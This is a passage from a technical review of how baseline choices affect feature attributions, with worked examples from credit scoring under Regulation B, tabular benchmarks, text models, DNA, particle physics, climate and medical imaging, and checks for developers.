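| Applicants who only just qualified | 15 and 70 | +0.05 | +0.075 | +0.125 |

With all applicants as the baseline, both columns count in this person's favour, because they have less debt and more income than average. The explanation is complete and correct, but it contains no reason for the refusal, because the lender is strict and being better than average isn't enough. Using either group of accepted applicants as the baseline produces two reasons, with income first.

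The full group of accepted applicants includes people whose applications were far better than necessary, so its attributions add up to more than the reduction in risk the applicant needs. The attributions against applicants who only just qualified add up to 0.125, exactly the amount by which the applicant's risk exceeds the limit. That group's average debt and income also match the fair row that Izzo and colleagues' method gives for this lender. Unlike the single row, the group consists of real people, and a lender can still form it when some columns contain categories.

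Baseline rows can also be chosen to exclude the effect of columns the applicant can't change, such as age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest copying the applicant's own values into those columns. Age then gets an attribution of 0, and the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline is attributed to other columns, such as education or debt. This is useful for advice, but if age had a large effect on the decision, the explanation won't show it.

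### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, official guidance for lenders already describes comparison groups of this kind. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on these notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires no particular method for selecting the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system, but it gives two examples. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below a group's average score for that factor. The groups are:

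- applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score"
- all applicants

The lender may also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either one.

If a scoring system adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls equal the Shapley values with that group as the background data. The commentary's two examples therefore correspond to the last and first rows of the lender's table, respectively. For the applicant with a debt of 20 and an income of 55, the first method selects income and then debt, while the second finds no factor on which the applicant fell below the average. A lender with a high bar would be wise to use the group that only just passed.

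The commentary is harder to apply to a model whose factors interact, such as a tree ensemble, because no factor has a score of its own. Shapley values can give each factor a number, but the commentary doesn't mention them. Whether they produce "substantially similar" results would be a legal judgement.

Two other parts of the commentary limit the choice of method. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. Conditional replacement can break this rule, because it can give a large attribution to a column the model does not use. The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A baseline that copies the applicant's unchangeable values could omit such a factor, so it is suitable for advice on how to qualify but not as the only source of the required reasons. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

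Lenders should check these passages against the current text of Regulation B, which the CFPB changed in 2026. The new rule was published on April 22 and took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The main changes concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes. The CFPB's own overview, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to how lenders select reasons for refusal, but another law firm, Orrick (2026), reports that the final rule expands the official interpretations for credit scoring systems.

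## Checking and reporting a baseline for tabular data

A lender can choose a sensible comparison group and still get a misleading explanation, for example because the software combines values from different rows into applicants who couldn't exist. Experiments on tabular data have ruled out a few baselines but haven't found one that is always best, so developers have to run checks on their own models.

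### Six baselines on five tables

Haug and colleagues made what they describe as the first empirical comparison of common baselines on tabular data. Their five data sets covered physical activity recorded by body sensors (561 columns), credit-card fraud (30), crime in US communities (100), spam emails (57) and the risk that criminal defendants reoffend (11). They tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They used one of these versions, KernelSHAP, which needs only a model's outputs, to explain a support vector machine, and the other methods to explain a neural network with one hidden layer. They kept the network small because larger ones tend to cancel out noise in their inputs, which would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

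For each method and baseline, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked columns with random noise and recorded how far the model's F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model detects. A sharp fall suggests the attributions identified columns the model relied on.

| Baseline | Value used for each column | Result |
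|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Average over a sample of training rows | Good |
| Constant | A fixed value, such as zero | Good |
| Blurred | Blend with neighbouring columns, averaged over random column orders | Good, almost identical to constant |
| Gaussian | The case's own value plus bell-shaped noise | Good |
| Uniform | Random value from the column's valid range | Often little or no better than random |
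| Most distant | The value furthest from the case's own | Often little or no better than random |

No baseline was best on every dataset, and on the fraud data all six did equally well. KernelSHAP did worse on the tables with many columns, whichever baseline it used, because it needs many more model runs as columns are added and the researchers had limited hardware.

Uniform noise had done well on photographs but failed here. Haug and colleagues suggest this may be because uniform and most-distant values can lie outside the real data. Suppose incomes in a table run from 0 to $1 million, but nearly everyone earns less than $100,000. The most distant baseline for an ordinary applicant is then $1 million. Applicants who earn $30,000 and $60,000 are $970,000 and $940,000 below it, so a linear model gives their incomes almost the same attribution. With an average of $50,000 as the baseline, the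 two attributions would have opposite signs. Morasso and colleagues describe a similar effect with integrated gradients, where a baseline far from the data gives very similar attributions to cases from opposite classes.

The success of the constant baseline doesn't justify using raw zeros, such as a blood sugar of 0. Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous columns, so the experiment didn't test such values, and their constant baseline, if it was zero, was close to their expectation baseline. Only two of the five tables had categorical columns, where a zero is arbitrary.

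The good result for Gaussian noise is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that this baseline resembles the data, but it is centred on the case being explained, so in a linear model each attribution is the column's weight times a random number unrelated to the case. Ranking columns by these attributions can still do well if the test mainly measures which columns the model uses in general. The test may also have favoured baselines near the average if its own noise was centred there, which is the same circularity that affects ablation tests on images.

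### Newer comparisons

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 agree that the choice of baseline matters for tabular data, but not on which baseline is best. In the deletion test by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, a row of zeros scored better than the mean row. Morasso and colleagues prefer a nearby row on the decision boundary, but their evidence comes from synthetic data.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared five attribution methods, rather than baselines, on income and credit-card default data. Katakam replaced the columns each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The methods' scores, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important columns.

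But the test ranked the columns once for the whole table, using attributions averaged over all the training rows. In Hentschel's house-price study, baselines that agreed on such averages sometimes disagreed about the most important column for an individual house. A test of overall rankings is therefore a poor guide for explaining individual decisions.

### Integrated gradients or Shapley values

The choice of method can also change an explanation, by an amount that depends on the baseline. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one column. They also agree on plain products such as x₁x₂x₃, but not on more complicated interactions such as x₁x₂².

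For the model x₁x₂², with input (x₁, x₂) and baseline (r₁, r₂), the attributions of x₁ are

Shapley value: (x₁ − r₁)(x₂² + r₂²)/2

integrated gradients: (x₁ − r₁)(x₂² + x₂r₂ + r₂²)/3

Subtracting one from the other leaves

(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)²/6

The disagreement therefore grows quickly with distance. If both columns are twice as far from the baseline, it is eight times as large. For the input (1, 1):

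| Baseline | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.31, 0.56) | (0.29, 0.58) |

Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows from each of two formulas, with every column spread evenly between −1 and 2, and trained neural networks on the results. They then explained 100 random cases against a baseline at the midpoint, 0.5. One formula was a sum of separate functions, so the explanation methods could disagree only because the network copied it imperfectly, and they disagreed little. The methods disagreed more on the other formula, which included products, maxima and an absolute value, but the disagreement was not much greater for the trained network than for the formula itself.

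Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big" and recommend Shapley values, which also work for tree ensembles. This advice is reasonable for a baseline in the middle of the data. But their simulations never put a column more than 1.5 units from its baseline value, so they are weaker evidence that the differences stay small when the baseline is a row of zeros or a comparison group at one extreme.

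### Questions that no baseline can answer

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. The sign of the income attribution can give the wrong answer, whichever baseline is used. Suppose the applicant earns $50,000 and three models score applications from income alone, measured in thousands of dollars, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Score at 30 | Score at 40 | Score at 50 | Score at 51 | Attribution, baseline 30 | Attribution, baseline 40 |
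|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

When income is the only column, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline's score. With a baseline income of 30, models A and B give income the same attribution, even though earning more would help the applicant in A and hurt in B. With a baseline of 40, A and B give different attributions, but A and C give the same one, and earning more would hurt the applicant in C too.

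Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its columns, each column's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. Suppose someone uses a column's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the case, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts". If the possible models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks, then

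specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two rates are how often the person recognises each of the two behaviours on the least favourable models. Their sum cannot be guaranteed to exceed 1, and tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem holds for any single baseline or baseline distribution, as long as some of it lies outside the small range around the case being asked about.

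Changing the baseline therefore can't make attributions a reliable guide to what would happen if the applicant changed something. Some baselines are still better than others, and attributions still have meaning. In model A, +0.20 is the correct difference between the applicant's score and that of someone earning 30. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose attributions do reveal how the model behaves, or to yes/no columns, which have no range of nearby values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the result as showing that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, but the theorem is about what users can infer from methods that are complete and linear.

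A guarantee about worst-case models might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approvals and the ages of shellfish. They changed one column at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with the mean row as the baseline than with a row of each column's lowest value. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, sometimes did much better.

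The mean row did badly here, although similar baselines did well in the test by Haug and colleagues. That test replaced columns with noise to find which ones the model relies on, whereas this one measured which way a small change would move the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed case. One run at an income of 51 distinguishes model A from models B and C. For ten columns changed together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect at least 90% of the relevant effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs.

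### State the question and score the baseline

The checks that follow are in a sensible order for a developer, because a failure early on can make the later ones pointless.

The first check is to write down the question the explanation should answer, including the comparison. "Why is this applicant's risk higher than that of applicants who only just qualified?" is a usable question. The check fails if the only available comparison is with a row of zeros and nobody can say why that comparison matters. It also fails if the real question is what would happen after a change, which calls for running the model on the changed case.

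The next step is to run the model on the baseline and compare the output with the value the question implies. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.3, a baseline of applicants who only just qualified should give an output of about 0.3. If it gives 0.12, the attributions will explain how an applicant's risk differs from 0.12 instead of from the cutoff. When the baseline is a set of rows, the output to compare is the average of the rows' outputs, not the output for their average row.

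The scale also matters, because many classifiers work in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before converting to a probability p. Suppose two background applicants have risks of 1% and 50%. Their average risk is 25.5%. Their log-odds are −4.6 and 0, which average −2.3, equivalent to a risk of 9%. An explanation in log-odds therefore has a different baseline from one in probabilities, even with the same background rows.

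### Look for rows that cannot exist

Some baseline rows are obviously impossible, such as an applicant with a loan-purpose code of 1.5. Impossible rows that the method creates from the baseline are easier to miss.

Suppose a table lists debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. The applicant has a debt of 20, an income of 40 and a ratio of 0.5. The baseline has a debt of 10, an income of 100 and a ratio of 0.1. Both rows are possible. A Shapley calculation also runs the model on the six rows that mix values from these two, and in all six the ratio doesn't match the debt and income. Integrated gradients has the same problem. Halfway along its path, debt is 15, income is 70 and the ratio is 0.3, when it should be about 0.21.

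Real background rows don't prevent such hybrids, as *RelShap* (2026) also warns. A developer can save a few hundred of the rows the software generates and count how many break a known rule. The baseline fails if most of them do, or if the model's outputs for them fall well outside its range for real rows. One remedy is to switch linked columns together and give them a single attribution, so that debt, income and their ratio would count as one feature.

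Dishonest developers can also exploit impossible rows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate against real people but whose explanations look harmless. This works because LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on artificial rows, where it can behave differently than it does on real ones.

### Verify completeness

If attributions from integrated gradients don't add up correctly, the calculation usually needs more steps. If adding steps doesn't fix the problem, the software may be using a different baseline or output scale from the one the developer intended.

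This check can't detect when KernelSHAP has used too few samples. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, KernelSHAP estimates attributions by fitting a linear model to the outputs for sampled sets of columns, and it forces them to add up to the correct total. One run might give two columns +0.3 and −0.1, and another might give them +0.1 each. Both add up to 0.2, so both pass. The error can only be noticed by running the calculation again with different samples.

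### Change the units and the encoding

An explanation shouldn't depend on whether a table lists temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. One can test this by converting a column, adding a step that converts it back before it reaches the model, and choosing the baseline again by the same rule. The predictions stay the same, so the attributions should too, but they often change if the rule is to use zeros.

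The mean row passes this test when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit but can fail when someone replaces incomes with their logarithms. The five incomes used earlier to compare the mean and the median have a mean of $228,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about $65,000. The median is the same either way. Shapley values computed from real background rows also stay the same, because the calculation swaps whole values and never averages them. Integrated gradients can change even with the same baseline, because a straight path in log-income is a curved path in income.

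Categories need a similar test. Renumbering the loan purposes or renaming "employed" as "unemployed" should change nothing. If a table uses one-hot columns, the comparison should use the sum of their attributions. Otherwise an explanation can list "smoker: no" and "not a smoker" as two reasons, an example from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025).

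Their experiments show how much an ordinary change of encoding can alter an explanation. They used SHAP to explain a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important column. They then grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model was the same, but age dropped to fifth place and its attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37. In other cases it moved by as many as 20 places. Merging some racial categories reduced the importance of race to almost nothing.

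Grouping ages discards information, unlike changing units, so some change in the explanation is legitimate. But a company could use grouping to make age or race seem unimportant without retraining the model, so an auditor should ask for the explanation in the original columns.

### Repeat with other defensible baselines

The next check is to repeat the explanation with two or three baselines that suit the same question. A lender might first use applicants with a risk between 0.29 and 0.30, then widen the range to 0.27–0.30. The comparison should record the signs of the attributions as well as their ranks, because a change of baseline can reverse a sign, as it did for the patient with low blood sugar.

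Some of the differences may be sampling noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on four tables, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time. In one example, a model confidently refused an applicant a loan. The main reasons in one run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the applicant's current account and credit history.

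The experiments didn't fully control how SHAP sampled sets of columns, so the background rows may not account for all the variation. A developer should still rerun the original baseline several times before trying another, to see how much the explanation changes by chance.

To compare the top k columns of two explanations, Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance:

1 − (columns in both lists)/(columns in either list)

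If one list is income, debt and age, and the other is income, debt and late payments, they share two of four columns, so the distance is 0.5. The two lists of reasons for refusing the loan share nothing, so their distance is 1. Comparing only the sizes of the attributions can miss such changes. If two columns go from 0.10 and 0.11 to 0.11 and 0.10, each attribution changes by only 0.01, but the applicant gets a different main reason.

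A stable explanation isn't always the right one. Using cluster centres as background data made explanations more consistent between runs, but they could differ sharply from those based on all the training rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that changing the background changes the quantity being estimated.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers present the result as the one true answer or don't say which baseline they used. That seems right when two baselines answer different questions. But if an applicant's main reason changes between two equally good versions of the same comparison group, naming the group doesn't solve the problem. The lender should report both reasons, or say that the data don't clearly favour either.

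### Try a model with a known answer

The last check is to run the same software on an artificial problem, as Tan did with small generated tables. A formula written by hand is the best starting point, because a trained model may not have learned the intended rule.

Katakam's artificial tables illustrate the difficulty. Each had 5,000 rows and 20 columns, and most of the columns had no effect on the correct class. The results below show the share of total attribution that went to those irrelevant columns. Integrated gradients used the mean row as its baseline, and SHAP used 200 training rows.

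| Rule that determined the class | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Equal attribution to every column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of 5 columns | 24.5% | 16.0% | 75% |
| Curved functions and products of 5 columns | 45.3% | 40.9% | 75% |
| Products and sums of 6 columns | 52.6% | 49.6% | 70% |

The networks may be part of the reason both methods appear to fail so badly in these figures. On the two harder tables, the networks classified every training row correctly even though Katakam had added random errors to the scores behind the classes. They must have memorised some of those errors, and may have used the irrelevant columns to do it. If so, the attributions were correct about the networks and wrong only about the rule behind the data. A handwritten formula avoids this ambiguity because, with independent replacement, a column that the formula doesn't use must get an attribution of exactly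 0.

Tests with known correct attributions can also depend on a baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small models for testing explanation methods, defines its correct attributions relative to a baseline, which is zero by default. Reproducing those attributions with a zero baseline shows that the software works, but not that zero was a good choice.

A developer can test a baseline on a model built to decide for a known reason that a bad baseline would miss. With the earlier employment model, for example, the explanation for an unemployed applicant should include the lack of a job. If employment gets an attribution of 0, the baseline has failed, even though the software did the arithmetic correctly.

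### What to disclose

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its authors offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. They fill it in for a model that predicts loan defaults:

| What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Tree ensemble, probability of default for one applicant |
| Features and any grouping | 14 columns |
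| Baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| How the method fills in absent columns | Independent replacement |
| Path or sampling method | Exact Shapley calculation for trees |
| Mathematical properties | Completeness, symmetry and several others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Exact, with no sampling error |
| Sanity check | Very different attributions from a randomised model |
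| Measure of accuracy or stability | Mean squared error of 0.012 when predicting the effect of small random changes |
| Known weaknesses | Correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio |

A reader could largely reproduce an explanation from these entries, but the claim of no sampling error is too strong. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 background rows, and a different 1,000 could give somewhat different attributions. The report should therefore include the rows or a way to recreate them.

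The checklist also covers which baseline someone used, but not why they chose it. For tabular data, the report should add the question the baseline was chosen to answer, the model's output for that baseline, and the results with other defensible baselines.

These additions can be short. For the refused applicant in the previous section, the lender could state that the comparison group was applicants who only just qualified, that their average risk was 0.3, and that income was still the main reason for the refusal when the comparison group was all accepted applicants.

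## Baselines for text, scientific measurements and medical scans

Many kinds of data fall between photographs and tables. A black image seems to work as a baseline for handwritten digits because it is a valid input, looks empty, gets a class score near zero and has the same value at every pixel. Other data meet only some of these conditions, and even data laid out like an image may not meet them all.

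| Data | What an all-zero input means | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Numbers that belong to no word | Images, if the model has learned a symbol for a missing word |
| DNA sequence | No letter at any position | Images, because every position uses the same four letters |
| Particle collision | No energy, and angles that point in a particular direction | Tables |
| Map of temperatures in Celsius | A planet at freezing point everywhere | Tables |
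| Chest X-ray | Black, which is also how air looks | Depends on the disease |

### The all-zero embedding

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients gives each of these numbers an attribution, and these attributions add up to the token's attribution.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding in the baseline to zero. No token has this embedding, so the baseline isn't a valid input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and a length of zero is the extreme case. For example, if "the" has the embedding (0.1, −0.1) and "when" has (2, 1), their lengths are about 0.14 and 2.24, which would make "the" the less important word.

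They tried this on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" received high attributions for numerical answers, as they should. The name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer, which exposed a flaw in the network. These results are sensible, but they include no comparison between zero and other baselines. The argument also depends on training making unimportant embeddings small, which may not happen in every network.

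### Padding and mask tokens

Many developers instead use a token from the model's own vocabulary, such as the padding token or the mask token. The padding token fills out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The mask token replaces the hidden words that models such as BERT learn to guess during training. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) keep the markers for the start and end of a text in the baseline whichever token they use, so the markers get no attribution.

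Padding also works as a baseline for data that resemble text. *BiPETE* (2025) treats health records as sequences of codes and uses a sequence of padding tokens as the baseline to explain predictions of alcohol and substance use disorders. A diagnosis the patient never had isn't in the sequence, so it can't receive an attribution, just as absent words can't in the spam filter.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a real word. The mask token has stood in for all kinds of words during training, so it should be about equally close to all of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but suspect that training does alter the padding embedding. They measured a model's output for texts that consisted only of one token or the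 other:

| Length of text | All mask tokens | All padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 tokens | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 25 tokens | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 100 tokens | 0.07 | 1.12 |

The mask token meets the near-zero condition only for longer texts, so a developer explaining a model's predictions on short messages would have to check the score for texts that short.

Enguehard tested the mask and padding tokens as baselines for integrated gradients on three models and three sets of film reviews. The test hid the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how far the prediction fell. The mask baseline did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In one, the prediction fell by 0.534 with the mask baseline and by 0.186 with padding. But a test that hides words may favour a baseline that hides them in a similar way, a problem that also affects ablation tests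 on images.

Enguehard also proposes a method that replaces one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. It performed about equally well with either token. By completeness, the attributions of a word's numbers add up to

F(sentence) − F(sentence with that word masked)

This is what occlusion gives, so running the model once per word, without any path, would produce the same scores apart from a final rescaling. The method therefore shares occlusion's weakness when words can substitute for each other, such as "excellent" and "wonderful" in one review.

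### A text test with known answers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a test that needs no filler. The researchers inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token, and in the others it depended on a combination of tokens or on their order. Networks trained on these texts were almost 100% accurate on new texts with planted tokens. Networks trained on the original texts scored 50%, so the planted tokens were the only useful clue.

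A good explanation should rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the average precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, over three data sets and three kinds of clue. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
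| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Size of the gradient, no baseline | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The zero baseline worked fine for the LSTM but poorly for BERT. On BERT, it gave the same precision as multiplying the gradient by the input, so the many steps along the path did not improve precision. This may be because BERT rescales each token's numbers to a standard size before using them, so halving them all changes very little.

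The mask token was the best of the three baselines for BERT. Plain gradients did far better, but they show only how strongly a token matters, not whether it counts for or against the label. The mask token's advantage depended on the output scale. When the researchers explained probabilities instead of raw scores, its average fell to 0.46, about the same as for zeros.

When LIME was used on BERT, hiding words with the token for unknown words usually worked better than hiding them with the mask token. The researchers suggest that this is because developers train BERT with masks at first but usually not when they adapt it to a particular task, so the network may partly lose what it learned about masks.

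### Models without a mask token

Autoregressive models, which include most chatbots, learn by predicting the next token and usually have no mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest using zeros or padding as the baseline for them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects both, because these models never learned to treat either as missing information. The model in that paper was trained with masking, so replacing a token with a mask gives it a kind of input it saw in training.

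Some evidence supports this objection. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that texts with erased, masked or zeroed tokens were out-of-distribution for models trained to follow instructions. Replacing the tokens with words generated by another language model avoided the problem. Models trained for one task were less sensitive to these changes. For a chatbot, it seems safer to compare the text with another plausible text than with an empty one, although someone then has to decide what that text should contain.

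### Shuffled genetic sequences

DNA is a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which networks usually receive as four one-hot columns per position. Four zeros represent a position with no letter, which is as unfamiliar an input as the applicant with no loan purpose. Shrikumar and colleagues reported sensible results on DNA with two other baselines. One sets every position to the average frequencies of the four letters. The other uses several shuffled copies of the sequence being explained and averages the resulting attributions.

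Shuffling suits networks that look for motifs, which are short patterns such as the place where a protein attaches. A shuffled copy has the same letters in a different order, so most motifs disappear. A stricter kind of shuffle also keeps the number of times each letter follows each other letter. Suppose the motif is CAG:

| Version | Sequence | Neighbouring pairs | Contains CAG |
|---|---|---|---|
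| Original | ACAGAT | AC, CA, AG, GA, AT | Yes |
| Letters preserved | TGCAAA | TG, GC, CA, AA, AA | No |
| Letters and pairs preserved | AGACAT | AG, GA, AC, CA, AT | No |

Preserving pairs of adjacent bases keeps the shuffled copies realistic. In human DNA, for example, C is followed by G much less often than expected by chance. A plain shuffle creates too many of these pairs, and the attributions may then partly reflect how the network responds to them.

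With a single shuffled copy, any position that gets its own letter back receives no attribution. If the four letters are equally common, this happens at about a quarter of the positions, so users average over many copies. Attributions based on shuffled copies also can't show the effect of anything that shuffling preserves. If a network's score rises with the overall share of G and C, the copies score higher too because they have the same share, and the effect cancels out of the total that the attributions explain.

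The same trick wouldn't work on a row of a table, because an age can't take the place of a blood sugar.

### Particle collisions

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark. The other collisions, called the background, came from ten known processes. The data were tabular, with each collision listed as momenta, masses, distances and similar quantities.

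They give three reasons why a row of zeros is unsuitable. First, some of the quantities can never be 0. Second, an angle can run from −π to π, so 0 is a specific direction, not a missing value. Third, the row generally doesn't describe anything physical, so differences from it are hard to interpret.

Physicists want to know what distinguishes the new particle from the background, so Bardhan and colleagues used background collisions as baselines. They drew about 20 from each process and averaged the attributions over all 200. A second version gave more weight to more common processes.

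The sum of the particles' sideways momenta ranked first with all three baselines. The researchers also expected high attributions for the momentum of the lepton (an electron or similar particle) and for missing energy, but neither was among the top features with the zero baseline. Some particle-jet masses ranked in the top five with both the zero baseline and the unweighted average, although those masses hardly separate the new particle from the background. They ranked much lower with the weighted average.

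The researchers then trained new networks on only the highest-ranked quantities. With fewer than about 15 quantities, networks were more accurate if the rankings came from using background collisions as the baseline. With more quantities, the choice of baseline no longer mattered. An ablation test showed no clear pattern, probably because many of the quantities overlap.

Retraining avoids having to choose a filler, but it measures which quantities are useful for the task, which may not be the ones the original network relied on. The study also compared one unrealistic baseline row with 200 realistic ones, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from realistic baselines and how much from averaging.

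### Brain recordings

A flat line is a poor zero-information baseline for a brain recording because it would be an alarming finding or a sign of a loose electrode. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out that activity in a resting brain is rarely zero and draws baselines from the data set instead.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines for a network that detects depression from electrical brain signals. One is all zeros, and the other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The noise keeps the general size of the signal but destroys its temporal pattern, much as shuffling does for DNA.

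### Weather and climate

Weather maps are grids, like photographs, but a zero in them represents a physical state. Higgs, Jones and colleagues examine this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026) using Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that is a simplified model of a heated fluid and a standard example of chaos. They trained a network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, they could calculate each type of explanation both from the network and from the equations.

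In the original units, the all-zero state is not on the system's butterfly-shaped path, so attributions measured from zero explain departures from a state that never occurs. If a developer standardises the inputs first, zero becomes the average state, as it does in a standardised table.

The explanations fell into three groups:

- Plain gradients, which have no baseline.
- Methods with a built-in baseline, usually zero, such as layer-wise relevance propagation.
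- Methods with a baseline chosen by the user, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. The researchers used the average state.

For the two groups with baselines, attribution sizes generally had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the equation-based version of the same calculation, though one variant of relevance propagation was an exception. The correlation with the other group's version was only 0.19 to 0.33. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the groups answer different questions and are not better or worse estimates of one true explanation. But the groups also use different formulas, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

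Earlier work by Mamalakis and colleagues in 2023, which Higgs and colleagues summarise, shows that effect more directly. A network received a map of average temperatures for one year and predicted the global average, which was 15.4 °C for 2022. The researchers kept the network and changed only the baseline map:

| Baseline map | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Broad attributions across the tropics and subtropics |
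| Average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Land and mid-latitude oceans stand out |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3 °C? | Small attributions everywhere |

Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered much more here than the choice of method. For a climate scientist studying global warming, the first map would mainly show that the tropics are hot.

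### When black is a symptom

Black can be a sign of disease in a medical scan. Doctors diagnose swallowing disorders with manometry, which records pressure along the gullet and displays it as a picture. Low values show that a contraction is weak or absent. On a chest X-ray, air that has leaked around a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area.

A black baseline hides these pixels, as it hid the black parts of the killer whale, although they are the ones a doctor needs to see. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask more of a baseline than a neutral score. Their definition of "semantic missingness" has three conditions:

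- The classifier finds no evidence of the disease in the baseline.
- The baseline is a plausible scan.
- It is as close as possible to the patient's own scan.

A healthy version of the same scan would satisfy all three, but it rarely exists, so they generate one. Their first method compresses the scan into 512 numbers and adjusts these until the classifier classifies the reconstructed scan as healthy with 99% confidence. Their second method uses a diffusion model but not the classifier. The diffusion model adds noise to the scan, then removes it while steering the result towards a healthy image.

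A scan that the classifier confidently classifies as healthy contains the patient's anatomy and a clear diagnosis, so it isn't a zero-information baseline. Attributions measured against it explain why a scan looks diseased rather than healthy, as GANMEX explains why a fruit is an apple rather than an orange.

### Results on three kinds of scan

Geiger and colleagues evaluated the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours. Each had a mask marking the diseased area. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the mask, so lower is better.

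| Baseline for integrated gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| One random healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Average healthy scan | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 healthy scans, attributions averaged | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated from compressed scan | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Generated by diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

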